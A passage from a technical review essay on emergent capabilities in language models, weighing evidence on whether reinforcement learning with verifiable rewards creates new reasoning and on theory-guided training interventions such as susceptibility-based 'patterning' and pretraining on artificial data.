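The peak in variation is weaker evidence of a phase transition than it looks, because even a gradual switch between two path lengths produces one. If a walker switches from paths of 15 steps to paths of 5, and a share $q$ of its paths are already short, the variance of the length is $100\,q(1-q)$. This is about 5 when $q$ is 5 or 95 per cent and 25 when $q$ is one half. A phase transition would also require the peak to sharpen as the network grows. The power law is very shallow, since a tenfold increase in length lowers the probability by only 31 per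 cent. The simulation also stops all paths at 200 steps.

The practical results are more impressive. Cai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model in stages on Matsubara sums, calculations in quantum field theory that get harder as the number of loops in a diagram grows. After training on problems with up to two loops, the model's accuracy on three-loop problems rose from 0.9 to 9.5 per cent. A general model with 671 billion parameters scored 1.1 per cent. However, the researchers found the critical point at each stage by monitoring training, so the method gives a rule for when to stop but doesn't predict when the jump will come. The comparison also lacks a model trained on the same problems but stopped at a different point.

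### Whether RLVR adds new reasoning

All these theories assume that something new forms during reinforcement learning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that current RLVR mostly makes a model more likely to use reasoning it already had. They judge this by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, then the chance of solving it is

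$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.01$, a model will usually fail on the first attempt but has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding within 256.

Yue and colleagues compared base models of up to 32 billion parameters with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts increased. In one run, training raised first-attempt accuracy on held-out mathematics problems from 10.2 to 28.3 per cent, but the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 69.1 to 63.9 per cent. Given repeated attempts at 30 AIME problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

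Both changes can happen at once. Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 20 to 90 per cent and lowers it on another from 1 per cent to zero. The average first-attempt success rate rises from 10.5 to 45 per cent, but pass@256 falls from 96 to 50 per cent. Competition at a shared node could cause this, but so could any training that concentrates on what already works.

Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's answers, but they checked this on only two problems. Distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger one, did expand the range of problems a base model could solve.

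Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that a base model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. They count an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer are right. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead of its base model on AIME problems at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The gap was especially clear on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. The difference was less apparent on two easier problem sets, and the training brought no improvement on Minerva.

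The two groups disagree about how often base models reason correctly. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it solved, and judged that five of the six problems had at least one valid solution. Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge solutions, checked some of its verdicts by hand, and found that many of the base model's solutions were flawed. Yue's sample is tiny, while Wen's judge makes mistakes and could undervalue a base model's terse but valid reasoning, because solutions must be complete as well as accurate to pass.

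Wen and colleagues also prove a theorem about why rewarding answers alone can improve reasoning. Let correct reasoning lead to the right answer with probability $\alpha$ and incorrect reasoning with probability $\beta$, and let a share $p_c$ of attempts reason correctly. In a large group, the average reward is $\mu = p_c\alpha + (1 - p_c)\beta$. The update then pushes the two kinds of attempt by, on average,

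$$\frac{\alpha - \mu}{\sigma} > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\beta - \mu}{\sigma} < 0,$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the rewards. With $\alpha = 0.9$, $\beta = 0.2$ and $p_c = 0.1$, two thirds of the right answers come from wrong reasoning, yet the push is $+1.42$ for correct reasoning and $-0.16$ for incorrect reasoning. But this theorem is about changing the probabilities of attempts that the model already makes. It explains how RLVR can improve reasoning, but Yue and colleagues could accept it without changing their conclusion.

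### When a solution counts as new

A language model gives almost any text some probability, so nearly every solution is already present in a trivial sense. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, therefore treat a model as incapable of a task if it fails all of 128 attempts, and as capable once it succeeds at least one time in eight. Making each step of a solution more reliable can move a model from incapable to capable, because the steps' success rates multiply, as they do under exact-match scoring. With five independent steps, raising the success rate of each from 30 to 70 per cent raises success on the whole problem from 0.24 to 17 per cent.

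Wang and colleagues trained several models on single operations from four artificial algebraic systems, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. After training, the models could solve 22.6 per cent of the tasks that the base models had always failed, with an average success rate of 60 per cent. Success on a whole chain correlated with the product of the success rates for its individual steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96. Some models also got worse at operations they had previously mastered.

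Whether these capabilities count as new depends on how many attempts the base model gets. A base model that solves a problem in 0.24 per cent of attempts has a 73 per cent chance of failing 128 times in a row, but a 91 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. Wang and colleagues would usually count such a problem as newly solved, whereas Yue and colleagues, who allowed up to 1,024 attempts on some tests, would usually say that the base model could already solve it. The practical change for a developer is large either way, because users rarely try a thousand times.

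*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that some problems a base model failed in all of 256 attempts became solvable during training. This test needs a control, because a base model with a success rate of 0.2 per cent on each problem would fail all 256 attempts on 60 per cent of them, and would solve 40 per cent of those failed problems in a second round of 256 without any training. A stronger result from the same paper, which does not depend on this selection, is that training only on the hardest problems raised pass@256 above the base model's level, while training on easier ones could lower it further. The loss of coverage that Yue and colleagues observed may therefore come largely from overtraining on problems that the model already solves. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise places the potential loss among problems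 that a base model solves only occasionally, because it has little coverage to lose on problems it can rarely or never solve.

### Combining old skills

If RLVR adds anything, it is most likely the ability to combine existing skills. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught models individual functions, then used reinforcement learning to train them on combinations of those functions. The models learned to combine functions, and this ability transferred to a second task for which they knew the basic skills but had received no reinforcement learning on combining them. Ordinary next-token training on the same data did not produce this transfer. Greater reliability at each step would not explain these results, so the models seem to have learned something general about combining steps.

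Other experiments limit this conclusion. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that mastered two mathematical skills separately almost always failed when a problem required both. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of calculations in which each result feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning extended the ability to chains of three to five calculations if the earlier supervised training had included chains of two. It brought no improvement if that training had included no chains, even though the model could do each calculation on its own. The paper acknowledges that this conflicts with the findings of Yuan and colleagues.

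These results may differ because the model repeats one kind of operation in Wang and colleagues' chains and can read the next step from the expression, so reliable steps may be enough, whereas a problem in *OMEGA* requires it to work out how two methods fit together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly finds that practice on combined tasks improves the individual skills, but practising those skills separately may not be enough for the combined tasks.

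Tests on larger models also support practising combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of mathematics problems, joined so that the second needed the answer to the first, then tested them on chains of three. Compared with ordinary RLVR, this raised accuracy from 40 to 69 per cent for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58 to 78 per cent for a 30-billion-parameter one. These figures are averages over eight attempts, so they show that the models became more reliable, but not that the base models could never have found the solutions. OpenAI has not released the model that solved hundreds of open mathematical problems in 2026, so outside researchers cannot run the comparison on that model, where it would be most interesting.

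### Looking inside the models

Measurements of internal activity have not settled whether reasoning organises itself during reinforcement learning. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features whose link to reasoning was indistinguishable from zero early in RLVR and clearly positive by the end. It concludes that training built them from scratch. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines how models represent arithmetic errors and concludes that RLVR changes the final output distribution but not those representations. Both could be right, since they examine different things. A feature could also become active without any new mechanism, because the model has started to write a different kind of text.

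Researchers could recognise a new procedure more easily if they knew everything in the pretraining data. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrain a transformer on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, then apply RLVR. They can compare every rewrite the model makes with its pretraining data, which no outside researcher can do for a commercial model.

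### Forecasting gains from reinforcement learning

The dispute matters for prediction because a model cannot learn from a group of answers that all fail. With groups of eight, the pass@k formula implies that a problem with a success rate of 1 per cent will produce at least one correct answer in about one group in 13, and a problem with a success rate of 0.01 per cent in about one group in 1,250. A developer who measures success rates before training can therefore roughly forecast which problems the model will master first, without a theory of networks or phase transitions.

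Learning on long problems can also speed up as the individual steps improve. If a model's success rate on each of five steps rises from 30 to 50 per cent, the share of groups of attempts with at least one fully correct attempt rises from 2 to 22 per cent.

The structure of a problem matters as well as the number of steps. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which a model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Models mastered shallow expressions, balanced evenly between subtasks, before deep and lopsided ones. Among expressions of the same depth, those that were deeper on the right remained harder, so a forecast based only on the number of operations would have missed the difference. Multiplying the success rates of the steps would also have failed to predict the failures in *Select and Improve*,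 where models could do every step but had never seen steps chained together.

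## Whether interventions guided by theory work

Intervening in training is a harder test of a theory than forecasting, because a forecast can succeed just by extending a trend. Researchers who understand why a circuit forms should be able to predict which changes to the data or network will make it form sooner, later or not at all, and then train new models to check. Advocates of using theory to design training need these experiments to succeed, and they need the theory to beat simpler methods. A theory is of little use to a developer who can get the same result by searching the training text or trying a few settings.

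### Susceptibilities and patterning

The most developed attempt at a theory-guided intervention is patterning, in which researchers choose the structure they want a network to form and calculate which training data should produce it (Wang and Murfet, 2026, *Patterning*). This reverses the approach of interpretability researchers, who work out what formed inside a network that has already been trained.

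The calculation relies on susceptibilities. In physics, a susceptibility measures how strongly a system responds to a small change in its conditions, such as how much a weak magnetic field changes the magnetisation of iron. *Structural Inference*, by Baker, Wang and colleagues, applies the idea to language models by measuring how some part of the network changes when the mix of training data changes slightly.

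Researchers can estimate the response without retraining, using the same kind of noisy walk that gives the local learning coefficient $\lambda$. They let the weights of one component, say an attention head, wander around their trained values while the rest of the network stays fixed. At each step they record the rise in the overall loss, $\phi$, and the loss on one particular token, $\ell_x$. The susceptibility of the head to that token is

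$$\chi_x = -\mathrm{Cov}\,[\,\phi,\; \ell_x - L\,],$$

where $L$ is the overall loss. Suppose that whenever the wandering raises the overall loss, it raises the loss on $x$ even more. Then $\chi_x$ is negative, which means that giving $x$ more weight in training would leave the head less room to move.

With several measurements of structure, $\mu$, and several kinds of data with weights $h$, the susceptibilities form a table, and for small changes

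$$d\mu = \chi\, dh.$$

Patterning inverts this relation. The developer chooses $d\mu$ and solves for $dh$.

Take the network that has to detect cows but might detect grass instead. Both solutions fit the training photographs perfectly, so a Bayesian learner prefers the one with the lower $\lambda$. Suppose the data contain close-ups and landscapes, and the measured susceptibilities are

$$\begin{pmatrix} d\lambda_{\text{cow}} \\ d\lambda_{\text{grass}} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 30 & 10 \\ 10 & 20 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} dh_{\text{close-ups}} \\ dh_{\text{landscapes}} \end{pmatrix}.$$

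The developer wants to lower $\lambda$ by 1 for the cow solution and raise it by 1 for the grass solution. Inverting the table gives

$$dh = \frac{1}{500}\begin{pmatrix} 20 & -10 \\ -10 & 30 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.06 \\ 0.08 \end{pmatrix},$$

so the developer should reduce the weight of close-ups by 6 per cent and increase that of landscapes by 8 per cent.

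The method works poorly when different data have similar effects. If the first row of the table were 20 and 19 and the second were 19 and 20, the same goal would require removing every close-up and doubling the weight of the landscapes. The linear relation would probably not hold for such a large change. Some goals cannot be achieved because no available change in the data moves the structure in the desired direction. There are usually far more kinds of data than measurements, so many changes would in theory work equally well, and Wang and Murfet choose the smallest.

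### Hastening and preventing the induction circuit

Their first experiment used the 3-million-parameter transformer whose training Hoogland and colleagues had divided into five stages. It has 16 attention heads, so each token has 16 susceptibilities. Baker and colleagues had found that the table of these values separates induction heads from heads with other functions. One combination of the 16 values was strongly negative for tokens that complete a pattern from earlier in the text.

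Wang and Murfet multiplied the loss on those tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models with each weighting. With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With 2 or 4, they formed earlier and scored higher on the standard test. The models with a weight of 4 often had three induction heads, compared with one or two in the unmodified models.

Suppressing the pattern also altered the network's response to numbers, opening brackets and parts of words. All three modified weightings raised the loss on ordinary text, even the ones that strengthened the circuit. Measuring enough susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model once, though Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall for larger models.

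The experiment shows that the selected tokens affect the circuit, but not that susceptibilities were needed to find them. The only baseline was training with unmodified weights. According to the paper, the selected tokens reliably fit a simple definition of an induction pattern, a pair of tokens that has already occurred in the text. A short program could find such pairs with very little computation. This might not work as well, because Aoyama and colleagues found that more repetition in the data did not significantly change when induction heads formed. Training models on tokens selected by such a program would show whether susceptibilities are needed.

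Two smaller experiments in the same paper suggest that inspection can help researchers choose effective changes to training data. Wang and Murfet noticed that the model grouped space tokens by how many other spaces came before them. When they collapsed runs of spaces in the training text, the grouping lost its shape. When they turned half of the closing curly brackets into runs of up to 50, a similar grouping appeared for brackets. They chose both changes by looking at a map of the model's responses, without inverting anything.

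Changing ordinary training settings can also change when a circuit forms. By Aoyama and colleagues' formula, halving the batch size makes induction heads begin to form after about 35 per cent fewer tokens but 29 per cent more updates. Changing the batch size requires no measurements inside the network, but it can't suppress the circuit without affecting the rest of training.

### Choosing between two solutions to a bracket task

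The second experiment is closer to what advocates of design want, because it tries to control which of two computations a network learns. The task, from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), is to decide whether a sequence of up to 40 brackets is correctly nested. A network can check the nesting, or it can just check that there are as many opening as closing brackets. Both rules score perfectly in training because the training data leave out every sequence on which they disagree, such as "))((". The omitted sequences then serve as a test of which rule the network learned, since only a network that checks nesting gets them right.

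Wang and Murfet measured the susceptibilities of 30 trained networks to 1,024 training sequences. They then compared the three networks that most clearly checked nesting with the three that most clearly counted. Two kinds of sequence stood out:

- "Almost nested" sequences would be correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. Extra weight on these should raise $\lambda$ for the nesting solution and so favour counting.
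- "Almost equal" sequences have two brackets too many of one kind, and for much of their length they have had more closing than opening brackets. Extra weight on these should raise $\lambda$ for the counting solution and so favour nesting.

They built one new dataset around each kind and trained 100 new networks on each of the three datasets, using ten random seeds and ten orderings of the data.

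| Training data | Intended effect | Mean accuracy on the omitted sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" sequences | Favour counting | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" sequences | Favour nesting | 0.497 |

Both changes shifted the results in the intended direction, and the first eliminated the nesting solution in all 100 networks. This is impressive because both rules give the same answer on every sequence that Wang and Murfet added, so the new data gave no evidence about which rule was right.

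The explanation was correct for only one of the changes. "Almost nested" sequences raised $\lambda$ for the nesting solution and hardly affected it for the counting solution, as predicted. "Almost equal" sequences should have raised $\lambda$ for counting, but they lowered it for both solutions, and by much more for nesting. The difference in $\lambda$ still moved in favour of nesting, so the intervention succeeded, but by a mechanism that Wang and Murfet had not predicted. They suggest that the changes were too large for the linear relation to hold. This is plausible, because the new sequences replaced 37 per cent of the original incorrect sequences in one dataset and 67 per cent in the other.

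The theory also did not predict how many networks would learn each solution. A Bayesian learner would prefer the simpler one by odds of roughly $n^{\Delta\lambda}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $\Delta\lambda$ is the difference in complexity. With 200,000 examples, even a difference of 0.5 gives odds of about 450 to 1. If gradient descent followed this formula, nearly every network would learn the simpler solution unless the two were almost equally complex. But both the original data and the "almost equal" data produced some networks with each solution. The formula evidently does not describe how gradient descent arrives at one solution over the other, though it was useful for predicting the direction of the change.

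A person might have guessed both changes without the susceptibilities, but nobody has compared the susceptibilities with the guesses of people who had not seen the results. An "almost nested" sequence shows no error until its last two brackets, so a network that tracks the running total at every position gains little over one that only checks the final count. In an "almost equal" sequence, the count is nearly right but the nesting is plainly wrong early on, so a network benefits from checking the nesting. These explanations are easy to give in hindsight, and someone could equally have guessed that almost correct sequences would teach a network to check nesting more carefully.

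A more direct solution, using ordinary data selection, is to add some of the omitted sequences with the right labels. Wang and Murfet added only sequences on which both solutions agree, so their method could in principle help developers who do not have the omitted ones. But they used the omitted sequences to identify which of their 30 networks checked nesting and which counted. A developer who did the same would already have the examples needed to fix the problem. Patterning would be more valuable if researchers could tell the two solutions apart by examining a network's internals, without testing it on sequences on which they disagree.

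### A direct comparison with cheaper measurements

In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) compared susceptibilities with simpler measurements. They trained a 15-million-parameter transformer to generate 16-by-16 grids in which a connected path of filled cells runs from bottom to top. To make the training data, they filled each cell with a probability $h$ between 0.35 and 0.6 and kept only the grids with such a path.

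The aim was to find which values of $h$ would best teach the network to make connected paths. The overall susceptibility did not help, because it mainly reflected how far $h$ was from the middle of the range. The susceptibility for critical cells alone pointed clearly to small $h$. Critical cells are those that must be filled for the grid to have a path, given the cells the network has already seen. On retraining, the network learned faster with data weighted towards small $h$ and more slowly with data weighted towards large $h$.

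Hitchcock and colleagues checked whether three measurements that take less compute would have led to the same choice. The loss at each $h$ would not have, because it neither rose nor fell steadily with $h$. The size of the gradient was too noisy. The third measurement multiplied the gradient of the loss on grids with a given $h$ by the gradient of the loss on critical cells, which shows whether a step that improves the first loss also improves the second. Much like the susceptibility, it ranked the values of $h$ consistently throughout training, but it separated them less cleanly and changed sign twice while the network was learning to make paths.

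The theory therefore had a modest advantage over the best alternative that needs little compute. It is unclear how much this advantage matters, because Hitchcock and colleagues did not retrain networks on data chosen by the gradient method. Each susceptibility estimate used about 31 million grids (12 walks of 10,240 steps, with 256 grids per step), while the whole training run used about 17 million. With about as much compute as a single estimate, a developer could have trained one network with more small-$h$ data and another with more large-$h$ data, and seen which learned faster. Trial and error would take a lot of compute only if there were many possible changes to try.

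Large developers rarely choose data along a single scale like $h$, so patterning might still be worth using for them. The fairest comparison would be with existing data selection methods. Wang and Murfet discuss influence functions, which estimate how individual training examples affect a model's predictions, and methods that weight data to improve benchmark scores. They argue that patterning differs because it targets a model's internal structure, but they did not test it against either approach.

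### Biasing attention towards the right tokens

Other researchers have intervened in the network itself. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head to read 16 numbers and output the sum of each neighbouring pair, with the sums wrapping around at 17. The loss plateaued, then dropped suddenly. During the plateau, the network learned to copy the first number, which needs no addition, and otherwise tended to repeat the same number.

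The correct attention pattern for this task is known, because each output depends on just two inputs. Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention values at those positions by a constant throughout training, which shortened the plateau when the constant was 10 and lengthened it when the constant was 0.5 or 0.2. They also started new networks with some of the trained weights from an earlier run. Networks given the trained embeddings and attention weights learned quickly, with no significant plateau, but networks given the trained weights of the other layers got stuck as before. So the delay came from learning where to attend, not from learning to add.

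Baherwani and colleagues repeated the test on their artificial tasks by adding a constant $c$ to the attention score of each correct position before the softmax, which multiplies that position's weight by $e^c$ before normalisation. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 512 positions, the correct one receives 0.2 per cent. Adding 5 to its score raises that to about 22 per cent, so the network gets a much stronger signal from that position. On the odd-or-even task with eight relevant bits out of 16, networks learned the task in under 1,000 steps with this help, but made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without it.

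These effects are large compared with a sensible baseline, the same network without the bias. But biasing attention is limited as a way of producing capabilities, because the researchers supplied most of the solution. With ordinary text, a developer would not know which tokens the heads should attend to. Baherwani and colleagues suggest copying attention patterns from a stronger model, but someone would already need to have trained a model with that capability. The networks were also tiny, with one to four layers.

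### Changing the initial weights or the learning rate

Li, George and Silva (2024), in *Advancing Neural Network Performance through Emergence-Promoting Initialization Scheme*, derived an intervention from a general mathematical theory of emergence. In that theory, a system has emergent effects if observing the whole gives something different from combining observations of its parts. For a network whose layers have $n_i$ nodes, of which $a_i$ are active, they measure the potential for emergence by counting paths from inactive nodes to active nodes in later layers:

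$$E = \sum_{i<j} (n_i - a_i)\, a_j \prod_{k=i+1}^{j-1} a_k$$

For three layers of ten nodes, $E$ is 175 when five nodes are active in each layer and 400 when two, five and eight are active in successive layers. $E$ is higher when fewer nodes are active in early layers and more in later ones, so Li and colleagues shrink the initial weights of the early layers and enlarge those of the later layers.

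Higher values of $E$ are not always better, however. This small network reaches its maximum of 1,100 only when no nodes in the first layer are active, and it would then pass on little or none of its input. Li and colleagues find that performance improves and then worsens as they increase the scaling. They take the direction of the change from the theory and choose its size partly by experiment.

The results were good early in training. After one pass through ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, a standard image network reached 23.2 per cent accuracy with the theory-guided method, compared with 14.6 per cent with the usual initialisation and 19.2 per cent with a more elaborate method. On the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset, the gains depended on the network. A network without batch normalisation, a common stabilising technique, scored 46.2 per cent with the theory-guided method and 37.4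 per cent with the best alternative, which included a warm-up, an extra pass in which the learning rate rises gradually. When batch normalisation was added, the network scored 52.4 per cent with the theory-guided method and 53.5 per cent with the warm-up.

The comparison is confounded because Li and colleagues took the baseline figures from another paper and used a different learning rate, sometimes a hundred times smaller. Tuning every method the same way could change the ranking. On a German-to-English translation task, the scheme scored only slightly higher by the end of training, with 35.13 against 34.85 on the standard quality score. None of the experiments measured when a particular capability appeared, so they test whether the scheme speeds up learning in general, not whether it promotes emergence.

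*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (Gwern, 2024) proposes a more radical change that nobody has tested at the intended scale. Gwern would induce grokking by training extremely large networks for relatively few steps on small, varied datasets, with very high, cyclical learning rates. He expects such a network to perform poorly until near the end of training and then generalise much better than current models. He calls the idea speculative and "unlikely" to be right, and suggests trying it first on arithmetic and small images. If it worked, capabilities would be harder to forecast from test scores, which would stay low until late in training.

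### Early training on artificial data

The interventions researchers have tried on the largest models are among the simplest. They briefly train a model on sequences generated by rules before training it on text. They hope the model will form useful mechanisms, such as attention heads that track earlier tokens, before it has to learn vocabulary.

*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) used formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, such as strings of correctly nested brackets. *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) used the output of several simple algorithms. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used grids of coloured cells that change according to a small random network. Each sequence of grids follows a new rule, which the model must infer from earlier grids. *Lasting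 Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2026) concentrated on a memory task in which a model reads instructions to add and remove items and must then list what is left.

| Study | Largest model (parameters) | Result compared with training on text alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 1 billion | Same loss with 33% fewer tokens |
| Jiang and colleagues | 1.3 billion | Same loss with 55% of the data for text, 67% for code and 86% for mathematics |
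| Lee and colleagues | 3 billion | Up to 6% lower perplexity, reached up to 1.6 times as fast |
| Shinnick and colleagues | 360 million | No lower loss, but better answers to questions that need several steps |

Perplexity is $e$ raised to the loss, so a 6 per cent reduction corresponds to about 0.06 nats.

Theory contributed most to the first of these studies. Hu and colleagues drew on linguistics and complexity theory to predict that training on a formal language would help if the language had the kinds of dependency found in natural language and a transformer could compute it. Languages with both properties did help more than others. The attention heads that formed during training on the formal language remained important for the model's grammar after it had trained on text.

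Lee and colleagues made the strongest comparison with ordinary methods. They searched for the best learning rate and weight decay separately for each kind of early training, and one baseline replaced the cellular automata with good-quality web text. Training on the automata worked better, even when the web text had about ten times as many tokens, so ordinary data selection, at least in this form, would not have done as well. The gains on reasoning tests were smaller. The share of school mathematics problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6 to 37.9 per cent.

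This success doesn't clearly favour design over black-box optimisation. Lee and colleagues had a general reason to expect structured data to help, and they could control its complexity, which they measured by how much a standard compression program shrank it. But they found the best level of complexity by trying several. That level also differed between subjects, with simpler automata working better for code than for mathematics or web text. Defenders of black-box optimisation could reasonably call the study an unusually inventive search over training data.

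Much is still unexplained. For example, no theory predicted Shinnick and colleagues' finding that early training on a stack helps a model and early training on a queue does not. In a stack, the last item added is the first to be removed, and in a queue, the first item added is the first to be removed. After "add A, add B, remove, add C", a stack contains A and C, while a queue contains B and C. The models had similar losses after they were then trained on text, but on questions requiring several steps, those that had begun with the stack did better than models with no early training, and those that had begun with the queue did worse. On the hardest question set, the stack improved the score by up to 3.9 points out of 100. The gains were concentrated in questions where each step depends on the previous answer.

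Their controls do rule out some simple explanations. In a smaller model, shuffling the weights after training on the stack removed most of the benefit, so what carries over is more than a suitable overall size of weights. Timing mattered as well. Training on the stack helped most when it came first, less when it interrupted training on text, and not at all when it came afterwards. (Hu, Cai and colleagues also found that timing mattered for Annealed-RLVR, although their comparison changed other things too.)

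Jiang and colleagues had reported large savings using the same kind of data, but Shinnick and colleagues found no improvement in loss. They used a different optimiser, which made their baseline much stronger, and retuned its settings. Some of the earlier savings may therefore have come from a weaker baseline, though the studies also used different text. A developer who judged the stack task by loss alone would have rejected it and missed its effect on reasoning.

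Early training can also change when a capability emerges. Shinnick and colleagues fine-tuned small models to follow chains of one to four links between items. Models first trained on the stack learned chains of every length sooner than models trained only on text. Baherwani and colleagues looked for similar effects during training on text. They trained models with 160 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text, starting from random weights or from weights first trained on a formal language or cellular automata, with four seeds for each. Models with either kind of early training tended to learn sooner to complete a word that had already appeared in the text, even after counting the extra tokens. Neither kind consistently helped models continue a numbered list. One model first trained on cellular automata learned to identify the recipient in a sentence with two names, but its two counterparts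 with the same seed did not. No model learned to copy a string of digits during training.

Four seeds are too few to measure these effects well. If waiting times vary as much as in the simple search model, the average of four runs has a standard error of half its value. An intervention that halved the average wait could easily go unnoticed, and one that did nothing could appear to work.
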